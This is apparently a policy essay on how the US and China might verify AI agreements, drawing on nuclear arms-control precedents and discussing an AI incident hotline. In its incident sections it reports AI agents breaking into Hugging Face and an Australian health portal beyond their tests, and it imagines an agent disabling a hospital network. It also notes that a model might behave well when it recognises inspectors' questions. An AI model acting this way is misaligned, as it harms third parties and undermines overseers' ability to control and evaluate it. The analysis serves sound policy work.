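American and Soviet negotiators also had to worry that the other side would lie about keeping an agreement. In 1972 they solved part of the problem by limiting things they could see by satellite. Satellites show very little of an AI system, so negotiators need to know which limits on AI and which promises about conduct anyone could check.

### What satellites could see in 1972

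According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had worked hard on ways to verify an arms agreement without entering the other country. Missile silos suited this approach because they take months to dig and cannot be moved. A missile submarine hides at sea, but satellites can photograph it in the shipyard and in port.

The two governments therefore froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine missile tubes. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. The United States could have up to 710 launchers on 44 submarines, and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62.

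Several clauses of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) protected the count. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", the treaty's term for satellites and other monitoring equipment that a country operates itself. Each also promised not to deliberately hide its launchers. Neither could enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, since a bigger silo could hold a bigger missile. The Americans also wanted to ban mobile launchers, which are much harder to count, but dropped that proposal six days before the signing.

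The agreement did not limit warheads. A missile carries them under its nose cone, so a closed silo looks the same from above whether its missile has one warhead or three. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that half of America's land-based missiles would carry several warheads by 1975. If each of those carried three, as the Minuteman III did, the same 1,054 silos would hold about 2,100 warheads, twice as many as with one per missile.

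The Congressional Research Service (1982) attributes the choice to limit launchers partly to what each side could monitor. There were probably other reasons, since the American military might have opposed a limit on warheads even if satellites could have counted them.

### Counting rules and inspectors

Later negotiators filled some of this gap with *counting rules*, which turn something observable into a number that counts toward a ceiling. Under the SALT II treaty of 1979, once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, according to EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties*. For example, if the Soviet Union deployed 300 missiles of such a type and put single warheads on 100 of them, all 300 still counted as multiple-warhead missiles. The rule overcounted, but each side could observe the other's test flights, so nobody had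 to open a missile.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 introduced on-site inspection after Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to allow it. Inspectors could visit listed sites at short notice, and monitors stayed at the gate of one missile assembly plant in each country. The treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which made counting easier because a single missile found after the deadline for destroying them was proof of a violation.

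| Agreement | What it counted | How the sides checked | What the count missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites and other national equipment | Warheads, bombers and mobile missiles |
| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | Launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for multiple-warhead missiles | The same, with the rule about tested types | The total number of warheads |
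| INF, 1987 | Every ground-launched missile with a range of about 300 to 3,400 miles, down to zero | Data exchange and inspections | Missiles launched from ships and aircraft |
| START, 1991 | Up to 6,000 "attributed" warheads | Satellites, data, notifications and inspections | Some bomber weapons, so each side could deploy 8,000 or 9,000 |
| New START, 2010 | Up to 1,550 deployed warheads, with each bomber counting as one | The same kinds of measures | Warheads in storage and extra weapons on bombers |

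Under New START, the United States and Russia sent each other more than 25,000 notifications in 15 years, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced its limits.

None of these systems could catch every violation. The Congressional Research Service says START's checks aimed to detect militarily significant violations, and that a determined cheater could probably hide some weapons. Governments could accept that because ten hidden missiles would make little difference to a country that already had thousands of warheads. A single hidden AI training run could make much more difference, because the country could copy the resulting model to every data centre it owned.

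Evidence of cheating does not necessarily settle a dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia first denied that the missile existed. After the United States identified it, Russia denied that it had flown far enough to violate the treaty. The argument went on until the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Why a model is harder to count

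A missile takes a factory to build, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte portable drive. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit the places where each side destroyed its missiles. If a developer promised to destroy a dangerous model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy but could not be sure it had kept no others. But each copy needs chips to run, so the number of chips limits how many can run at once.

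A hospital could also use the same model to summarise patient records that an army uses to sort intelligence reports. Negotiators could try to restrict military models by forbidding developers to train them on weapons data. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention such a rule in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but note that narrow military uses may need only small AI systems, which are harder to monitor.

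A count of AI models would soon stop reflecting what the models can do. A developer can train a finished model further on finding software flaws, connect it to new tools, or let it compute for longer before it answers. It would still count as one model, just as a missile fitted with more warheads is still one missile. Inspectors who tested the model might know little about its abilities three months later.

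A rival can also imitate a model without stealing its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model on them, a technique called *distillation*. Critics of Beijing complain that Chinese developers have done this with American models. The imitator benefits from the first company's training without repeating all of it, so its own training run can stay under a ceiling. Companies can block suspicious accounts, but a treaty inspector who counts only chips or training runs would not see the copying.

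### What negotiators could count instead

Most proposals therefore count what developers need to build and run models.

| Substitute | How an outsider might count it | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records and inspections | Smuggled chips, and what people use the chips for |
| Data centres | Satellite photographs, building permits and visits | Small or disguised sites, work spread across several sites, and what the computers inside are doing |
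| Electricity | Utility records and power meters | Whether the power runs AI, other computing or a factory |
| Training computation | The developer's records, which inspectors check against its chips | Better methods, later improvements and imitation from outputs |

Of these, training computation most closely tracks what a model can do, but an outsider cannot see it. A photograph of a data centre does not show whether its chips were used to train a frontier model or to recommend videos. Baker and colleagues would start with chips because electricity and other inputs have broader uses. Owners would have to account for all large-scale work on their AI chips. This resembles the SALT II rule about tested missiles, since any computing the owner couldn't explain would count against the owner.

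The US restriction on foreign data centres from November already includes a counting rule that converts different chips into a total amount of computing power. A treaty would need a similar conversion, because counting chips alone would treat an old chip and a new one as equal.

### A training run that needs fewer chips each year

Suppose a developer trains a model using 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves during training. Training takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days, so the developer can finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips.

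If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a developer could produce an equally capable model with about 9,700 chips after one year and about 3,200 after two. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the power needed would fall over the two years from about 40 megawatts to 4.5 megawatts, which is much easier to disguise.

Researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold, or ninefold for the models with the best methods at the time, with a range of 3 to 40.

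| Yearly improvement in methods | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 29,000 | 14,500 | 7,250 |
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,700 | 3,200 |
| 6-fold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
| 9-fold | 29,000 | 3,200 | 360 |
| 40-fold | 29,000 | 725 | 18 |

The range is so wide partly because of how researchers calculate the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability score based on its test results. It estimates that better methods add 0.297 points a year when training computation stays the same, and that multiplying the computation by about 2.7 adds 0.168 points. A year of better methods is therefore equivalent to multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor is sensitive to the second estimate, and would be about 12 if that estimate were 0.12 and about 3 if it were 0.25.

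*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that gains from better methods depend heavily on the size of the training run, which is a reason to distrust any single rate. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but for small runs of 10¹⁶ operations the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. At 2023 levels of computing, most of the progress came from the switch to the transformer design. So someone trying to cheat with a few chips may benefit less from better methods than the table suggests, although runs of 10¹⁶ operations are far smaller than anything a treaty would cover.

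Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. At a threefold rate, the model in the example would still need thousands of chips after two years. At a sixfold rate it would need only 800, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller data centres to detect the training. A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. After two years at the threefold rate, 800 chips could train the model in 400 days, though by then the leading developers would have moved on to newer models.

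How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. If the two governments only want to stop either of them from getting far ahead, they can concentrate on the largest data centres, because the newest models have needed about five times more computation each year. If they want to stop anyone from gaining a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of chips each year.

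### How inspectors might check a data centre

Baker and colleagues offer one of the most detailed verification plans. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared AI work follows the rules, that it has declared all the work in its known data centres, and that it has no secret ones. Failure at any of these tasks could let cheating go undetected, since even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss work done in a hidden one.

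They describe six kinds of checks:

| Check | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they run, for confidential analysis | Each side has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
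| Sensors outside the chips | Power meters and other sensors estimate the total work, and trusted computers rerun parts of it | Nobody has solved all the technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal group might keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Each government uses its spies and intercepts | It is hard to prove a finding to anyone else |

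Suppose a developer says its 30,000 chips spent 100 days training one model. During training, the developer saved copies of the unfinished weights and recorded the data it used. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the training at random and rerun them on a small computer cluster that both sides trust. If a rerun produces the same weights the developer saved, that part of the account is probably true. Power meters show roughly how much computing the whole site did. If the declared work explains only 70 percent of that computing, the developer has to account for the rest.

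Small measurement errors could leave plenty of room to cheat. If a country had a million advanced chips and the meters could be wrong by 5 percent, 50,000 chips could be doing secret work without the inspectors noticing, which is more than the 29,000 needed for the training run in the earlier example.

Baker and colleagues say that cheaters could probably get around the technical methods, such as chip features, network taps and sensors, until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could begin sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work in a country that punishes leaks severely. Baker and colleagues' working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, concludes that governments could "eventually" verify compliance.

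Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more willing to use people, arguing in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. The 2025 draft treaty that Scher helped write relies on this approach. The outside evaluators in Amodei's September 2026 plan could see whether an American company kept its promises, but Beijing would have little reason to believe the evaluators unless it had helped choose them.

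Inspectors could steal model weights, learn a company's methods or find weaknesses in its defences. Baker and colleagues would use technology that protects secrets and would exempt smaller AI projects from monitoring. They also warn that careless monitoring could concentrate information and power.

A government may also accept a limit but refuse to let others verify it. In 2020 Russia agreed in principle to freeze its total number of nuclear warheads for a year, but it rejected American demands for verification and the deal collapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia and the United States had by then been inspecting each other's nuclear sites for three decades, whereas the United States and China have no such experience with AI.

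Even perfect checks would confirm only that a developer had followed the technical rule. Inspectors could prove that a model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations without knowing whether it could help someone build a weapon. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of a useful rule as a separate, unsolved problem. Comparing test methods might help solve it.

### Promises about conduct

Some conduct rules are easy to verify, but others depend on events that only one government can see, so conduct rules don't always need less checking than limits.

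| Promise | What the other side could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether the company has published one | Whether employees follow it |
| Test every model before release | How the released model behaves, and any published results | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Require two employees to approve any copy of the weights | Reports from staff, who would notice the rule in their daily work | A small group that gets around it |
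| Warn the other government of a serious accident | Accidents that damage computers in its own country | Accidents inside a laboratory |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Written procedures and demonstrations | What happens in combat |

A promise by China to test models before release is easier to check than the same promise by the United States. Most Chinese developers publish their weights, so American experts can download a model and run their own tests. Chinese experts can use the leading American models only through online services, some of which are closed to users in China. They cannot confirm that the company tested the same version it later released. Washington would have to offer other evidence, such as a report from a tester that both sides trusted.

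Public models show only part of what a developer does. As Baker and colleagues note, tests of public products would not reveal a model that a state was using secretly for cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might also recognise an inspector's questions and make the model behave well in response.

Governments can keep a promise to report accidents only if they learn about them. Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major companies to report serious incidents. If American companies had no such duty, for instance, Washington could break its promise because nobody had told it about an accident.

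### The human-control pledge

The understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting is the hardest of these promises to check. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes the 2024 Lima statement as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement itself is narrower. Using a program to sort radar signals and flag possible missiles for officers would break a promise to keep AI out of command and control, but not necessarily a promise that a president would decide whether to fire. Inspectors would need to know which promise the two governments had made before they could look for a violation.

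Drones are even harder to monitor. Suppose a drone finds targets by itself but waits for an operator to approve each attack. A software update could remove that step in minutes without changing how the drone looks. The drone might also run on a single small chip, which a count of large data centres would miss. Even if the army kept honest records, they would list an officer who approved a target every ten seconds as a human in control.

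Governments could still show each other how their systems are supposed to work. They could exchange written procedures, or demonstrate that a weapon stops and waits when nobody approves an attack. This would prove that the equipment can keep a person in charge, but not that commanders would use it that way in a war. If they let weapons attack without approval, a captured drone or a whistleblower might later reveal it.

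The pledge therefore depends mostly on whether each government wants to keep it anyway. A president has strong reasons not to let software start a nuclear war. But in a fight between two swarms of drones, the side that waits for human approval may lose, so both armies would be tempted not to wait. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also let each side judge its own safeguards, but neither superpower expected weaker safeguards to help it win a battle.

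### Learn first, or count chips first

People who want shared knowledge first can cite these difficulties. Negotiators do not know how much computation is dangerous, and any limit they chose would need frequent revision. Inspectors do not yet have reliable equipment, and engineers from both countries would have to examine any equipment together before either government trusted it. On this view, a limit signed now would either be too weak to matter or start years of accusations, as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests did.

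Others conclude from the same facts that talks should start with chips. A large training run still needs thousands of them, in buildings that are hard to hide. The chips become harder to track with delay, so counting them imperfectly now might be better than waiting three years for an excellent test.

Multiple-warhead missiles offer a precedent for this argument. Potter (1977) called it a persistent myth that the superpowers could have verified a ban only before they finished testing and deployed the missiles around 1970. Later treaties partly support him, since inspectors were eventually able to check warheads on deployed missiles. But START, the first treaty to put a ceiling on warheads, came 21 years after the first deployment, and by then each side had thousands. Delay left more warheads to limit but did not make counting them impossible. Delay could do more harm with AI, because inspectors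 cannot recover every copy of a model the way they can return to a known silo.

Counting chips would not settle how many each country may have. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and Congress responded by requiring future agreements to set equal limits. Export controls have kept China short of advanced chips, so Beijing would probably reject a freeze at today's numbers. Many in Washington would reject an equal ceiling, because it would either force American companies to switch off chips or let China build for years before the limit affected it.

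The two governments could start by declaring their largest data centres, without agreeing on a limit. They would not have to decide which models are dangerous, and inspectors could practise while the largest training runs are still easy to find. Declarations would bring much of the benefit of counting early and teach each side something about the other. But the side with fewer chips might not want to reveal how few it has, just as China has resisted disclosing its nuclear forces.

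Baker and colleagues suggest a possible incentive. If American officials could verify how a buyer used its chips, they might be able to replace some broad export bans with narrower rules, which would let companies sell more. Some designs would stop a chip from working if its owner broke the rules. That would answer the objection that, if chips were traded for safety, China could stop complying and keep the chips. But China would have to rely on foreign chips that someone else might be able to switch off, and it is building its own chips partly to avoid such dependence.

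## Warning each other of AI incidents

A government can warn its rival about an AI incident without letting in inspectors or accepting a ceiling. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September should therefore be one of the easier results of the dialogue to put into practice. It will also be an early test of the view that the two governments should first learn how the other side tests and contains its models. That learning can wait if officials can send useful warnings without knowing much about these practices; otherwise, the channel will not be much use until the exchange of practices has made some progress.

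### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing for a week after it ended, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were involved.

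An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal, reportedly in June, and the company reportedly didn't tell the government until September. Rivalry between governments can't explain that delay, since Australia is a close American ally.

Other laboratories later reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) concluded that the Hugging Face case made sustained communication between China and the United States "even more vital".

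### What the governments have disclosed

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the channel, which are worded almost identically apart from their names for the technology.

Chinese officials had been more reserved a few days earlier. Bessent had said he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal mechanism that included an emergency hotline. When, on 24 September, a New York Times reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm this, spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to earlier statements about the trade talks and suggested asking the department in charge, which he did not name, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026).

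After the summit, the Greek technology site Infocom (2026) noted that neither government had said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Bessent did not provide these details in his November speech, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). His remarks to CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting, as AsiaOne reported them, covered human control of military AI but not the channel.

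The scope is also uncertain. EconoTimes describes alerts about serious incidents involving "each country's" models. If someone alters an open Chinese model and uses it from a third country, it isn't clear whether Beijing would have to report a resulting incident, or would even know about it. Bessent seems to want such cases covered. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* reports that he spoke to Axios about AI agents and malicious actors, and that he said Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". The Taiwanese site UDN describes a channel for "major" AI emergencies, which may mean a higher threshold than Bessent's "serious" incidents.

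### What counts as an incident

Paul Triolo, Kyle Chan and Melanie Sisson gave VOA different answers about which AI incidents might prompt a warning. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

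*Incident reporting*, a set of draft rules for the United States and China, is more exact. Its reporting triggers include the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The table applies three of these triggers to the incidents of 2026 and to two hypothetical ones.

| Incident | Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Critical infrastructure down for over an hour (draft rules) |
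|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Australian health portal, 2026 | No, because it was in neither country | Probably not | Probably not |
| A stray agent shuts down a hospital network for 40 minutes | Yes | Depends on what happened to patients | No |
| Criminals use a Chinese open model to rob an American bank | Only if an agent broke in by itself | Yes, if the loss was large | Only if the bank's systems went down |

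The real incidents are the best evidence that the two countries need a channel, but neither would clearly have met a test based on harm. Triolo's trigger would catch more warning signs, but agents that browse the web may often stray where they have no permission to be, so it could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully.

The governments could get around this with two kinds of message. Staff would send an urgent alert if an agent was causing serious harm or still running out of control, and put lesser cases in a monthly summary. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which draws on nuclear, cyber and public-health channels, recommends keeping the line "operationally warm" through regular non-emergency exchanges, which the monthly summaries would provide.

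Sisson's distinction matters more for what officials do next than for whether they call. If the cause is an accident, the developer can help stop it. If criminals are responsible, the two governments need to find them, and police may have to keep some evidence secret. Officials often won't know the cause in the first hours, so requiring them to decide between accident and attack before calling would delay the warning.

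### Who reports, who answers and how fast

Triolo says that once companies have to report serious incidents at home, the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Both countries already have parts of a domestic reporting system. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a state office does not represent the United States in dealings with China. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. These rules work best when the victim is in China, and it is less clear whether they would require a Chinese developer to report damage its AI agent had done abroad.

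The line would also need people to answer it. Triolo expects technical staff to do this work full time, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Sisson would quickly alert the two leaders to any incident that affected nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. These suggestions are compatible if the technical staff receive every message and have a rule for when to alert the leaders.

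Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious office for handling these warnings, because of the split between expertise and authority that the Asia Society describes. An engineer at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation might understand an alert from Beijing but be unable to act on it, and a White House duty officer who could act might not know what to ask for.

*Incident reporting* would allow 48 hours for a notice, which is reasonable for a careful summary but slow when an AI agent is still active. International health rules give governments 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization about a possible international emergency once they have assessed it, and a virus usually spreads more slowly than software. Governments might do better to send a short alert within an hour of learning of a serious case and follow with the summary within 48 hours.

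Under the draft, the summary should include the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its effects, the follow-up measures and a *model card*, a document describing a model's abilities and test results. Most of this would help the victim. But a rival would also learn how good an unreleased system was from its model card, and the victim rarely needs to know that to repair a network. Given Triolo's warning about sensitive information, the two sides would do well to leave the model card out of the first alert.

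### A hospital loses its network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that goes beyond the test and disables the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Each stage of this case depends on a rule that the American and Chinese governments have not published.

A channel for AI incidents would need to let either side request information, as the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents did, because the victim may well notice an incident first. For example, an AI agent might break into a Chinese hospital's network and lock doctors out of their patients' records. The hospital's engineers could tell that there was an intruder, but not that it was an AI agent or who built it. After they reported it, the Chinese authorities might suspect an American system and want to ask Washington. They would have no agreed way to do so if the channel carried only warnings from the country whose model caused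 the incident.

Some hours later, the developer's engineers in California notice that the agent has been contacting computers outside the test. The company's lawyers want to finish an internal investigation before they tell anyone. Without a federal duty to report quickly, the company could stay silent for days.

Once a federal official has the company's report, she has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to send an alert. If the threshold is an hour's disruption, she can't tell whether it has been met, because only the Chinese know how long the hospital has been offline. The rule would have to let her send the alert if she suspects it has.

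It is now two in the morning in Beijing. If the contact is a member of He Lifeng's trade staff, that person has to wake up, understand the message and find someone at the cyber authorities, who then has to reach the hospital. Passing the alert between offices could take half a day unless each government has named one office that is open at all hours and can call everyone else.

The hospital's engineers want to know which connections to block and whether the agent has stopped. American intelligence officials may want to review every line of the warning before it is sent. If the two governments had agreed on a standard form in advance, they would already have settled what a warning should include.

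Finally, Chinese officials have to reply. Unless they must at least acknowledge the warning by a deadline, the Americans can't tell whether they have missed it, are checking it or are preparing to retaliate. While the Americans wait, Chinese newspapers may already be describing an American cyberattack on a hospital.

Officials could close most of these gaps without understanding AI. They could name an office, write a form and set a deadline for replies without knowing how the other country tests its models. But they would have trouble agreeing on which incidents are serious if they measured danger differently. And when an American engineer wrote that the agent was "contained", a Chinese engineer would need to know roughly how the company contains its agents before deciding whether to reconnect the hospital.

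The case only partly supports learning first. The two governments can open the line now, but they will get more from it as they learn each other's practices. Godek and Elmgren want the same dialogue to develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Chinese officials would learn more about American containment from a review of the Chengdu case than from a prepared briefing, and the Americans would learn how Chinese hospitals respond to an attack. The two delegations could begin with the Hugging Face incident, since much about it is already public. VOA's experts also thought an exchange about recent incidents could count as a success for the November round.

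### How earlier lines performed

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published soon after the Geneva talks, Ruhl (2024) suggested looking to the past for ways to reduce AI risks. Past hotlines have a mixed record, and their equipment seldom caused the problems.

The Washington-Moscow hotline worked well in the Six-Day War of 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship in the eastern Mediterranean. Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Kosygin that this was their only purpose. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could compare Johnson's explanation with what the aircraft did. The line also carried text instead of speech, which gave both sides time to translate and think.

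A warning can also reach a government without reaching the people who need it. Norway told Russia and other countries in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995. The notice did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated for what may have been the first time. The Chengdu alert could fail in the same way.

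The country at fault sometimes fails to warn its rival promptly. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan, apparently without hurting anyone. The two militaries had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly admitted an accident only two days later. This is probably the closest precedent for a stray AI agent, because a technical failure sent a missile into a nuclear-armed rival's territory and the government responsible had to admit an embarrassing mistake.

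China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused the call, and its defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries did not agree to restore high-level military contacts until the Woodside summit that November.

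A common explanation for such refusals is that Beijing thinks crisis lines encourage American forces to operate close to China by making it safer to do so. Beijing has less reason to suspect an AI channel in this way, because an American warning about a runaway AI agent may help protect a Chinese hospital. Still, Chinese officials could come to think the channel lets American companies keep running risky tests and apologise afterwards.

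The military contacts have improved since 2023. A working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the two militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shanghai talks began two days after the new American chip rule. But scheduled meetings can't show whether either side would answer a call in the next crisis.

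Warning channels seem to work better when they are used regularly. The United States and the Soviet Union opened round-the-clock centres in 1988 to exchange notices about missiles and inspections, and staff there grew used to handling them. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the same link for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interfering in the American election. The message got through, but it is hard to establish whether it changed Russian behaviour.

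A routine weekly message on a US-China AI line would at least show that somebody was monitoring the line. The line might also be harder to ignore in a quarrel, because staff could keep exchanging technical notices while their ministers refused to speak. The balloon case is a reason for caution, since a leader who wants silence can order the technical staff to stop too.

### Whether to believe a rival's warning

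Governments have used private channels to lie. In the autumn of 1962, Soviet leaders had Georgi Bolshakov, one of their intelligence officers in Washington, assure the Kennedys that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. American spy planes then photographed the nuclear missile sites. A government that had attacked a hospital on purpose could likewise call the attack an accident and hope to avoid retaliation.

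A bare claim that an incident was an accident is weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the Americans to claim an accident every time there has been one, and nine times in ten when the Americans have attacked. Hearing the claim should raise the officials' confidence in an accident only from 50 to about 53 percent.

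Suppose the Americans also send information that lets the hospital shut the agent out. If they would do that nine times in ten after an accident but only one time in ten after an attack, confidence that it was an accident should rise to 90 percent. Help is better evidence than an explanation because an attacker would usually have to give up the attack to provide it. Help is still not proof, since a patient attacker might give up access to one hospital to stay hidden in ten others.

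A false warning could do damage too. If Washington told Beijing that an AI agent was loose in China's power grid, operators might disconnect parts of the grid unnecessarily. They should check their own records for signs of the agent before they act, and the warning should list those signs. Sending a false warning would also lead the other side to ignore the sender's next one, but that might not deter a government about to start a war.

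Others object that sending a warning amounts to admitting fault. The Chengdu hospital might demand compensation, and American politicians might ask why the company was running the test. *Incident reporting* therefore recommends that notices be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and Logogram would also keep the channel voluntary. Officials could agree beforehand that neither side will treat an alert as an admission of blame, and could word a first alert as a report that an American system "may be involved".

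Such an agreement would help a government more with diplomats than with the public. Patients in Chengdu would know that their hospital had closed, and reporters would soon ask why. A voluntary system also lets a government stay silent in the cases that embarrass it most, as India did for two days. The Chinese topics reported by Yuyuan Tantian included what should happen if one side fails to report. The governments could combine that with the non-punitive idea by penalizing a side for hiding an incident but not for reporting one. Each side would then have to find out about incidents that the other had hidden, which is feasible when the damage is in its own country.

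Finally, an alert may give the other state useful intelligence. If an American alert named the software flaw that an AI agent had used, Chinese hackers could exploit the flaw until companies fixed it. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and some Western researchers suspect that the country's spies see these reports. Beijing has reason to worry too, because the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for its own use. After the agency's tools leaked, the WannaCry attack of 2017 used that flaw and disrupted hospitals across England.

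The sender of a warning can often leave out the flaw that the agent exploited. A hospital can disconnect a machine or block a connection without learning how the agent got in, and the sender can give a fuller account after engineers have fixed the flaw. Any warning still reveals that a company has an agent capable of causing the incident, though the victim would probably have worked out part of this from its own damaged network.

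Washington might at first send many more alerts than it received, because most of the AI incidents that became public in 2026 involved American companies. American officials would then have to decide whether receiving few alerts meant that Chinese agents were behaving well, or that Chinese developers had failed to notice or report what their agents did. To judge that, they would need to know how Chinese companies monitor their agents and what those companies must tell their own government.
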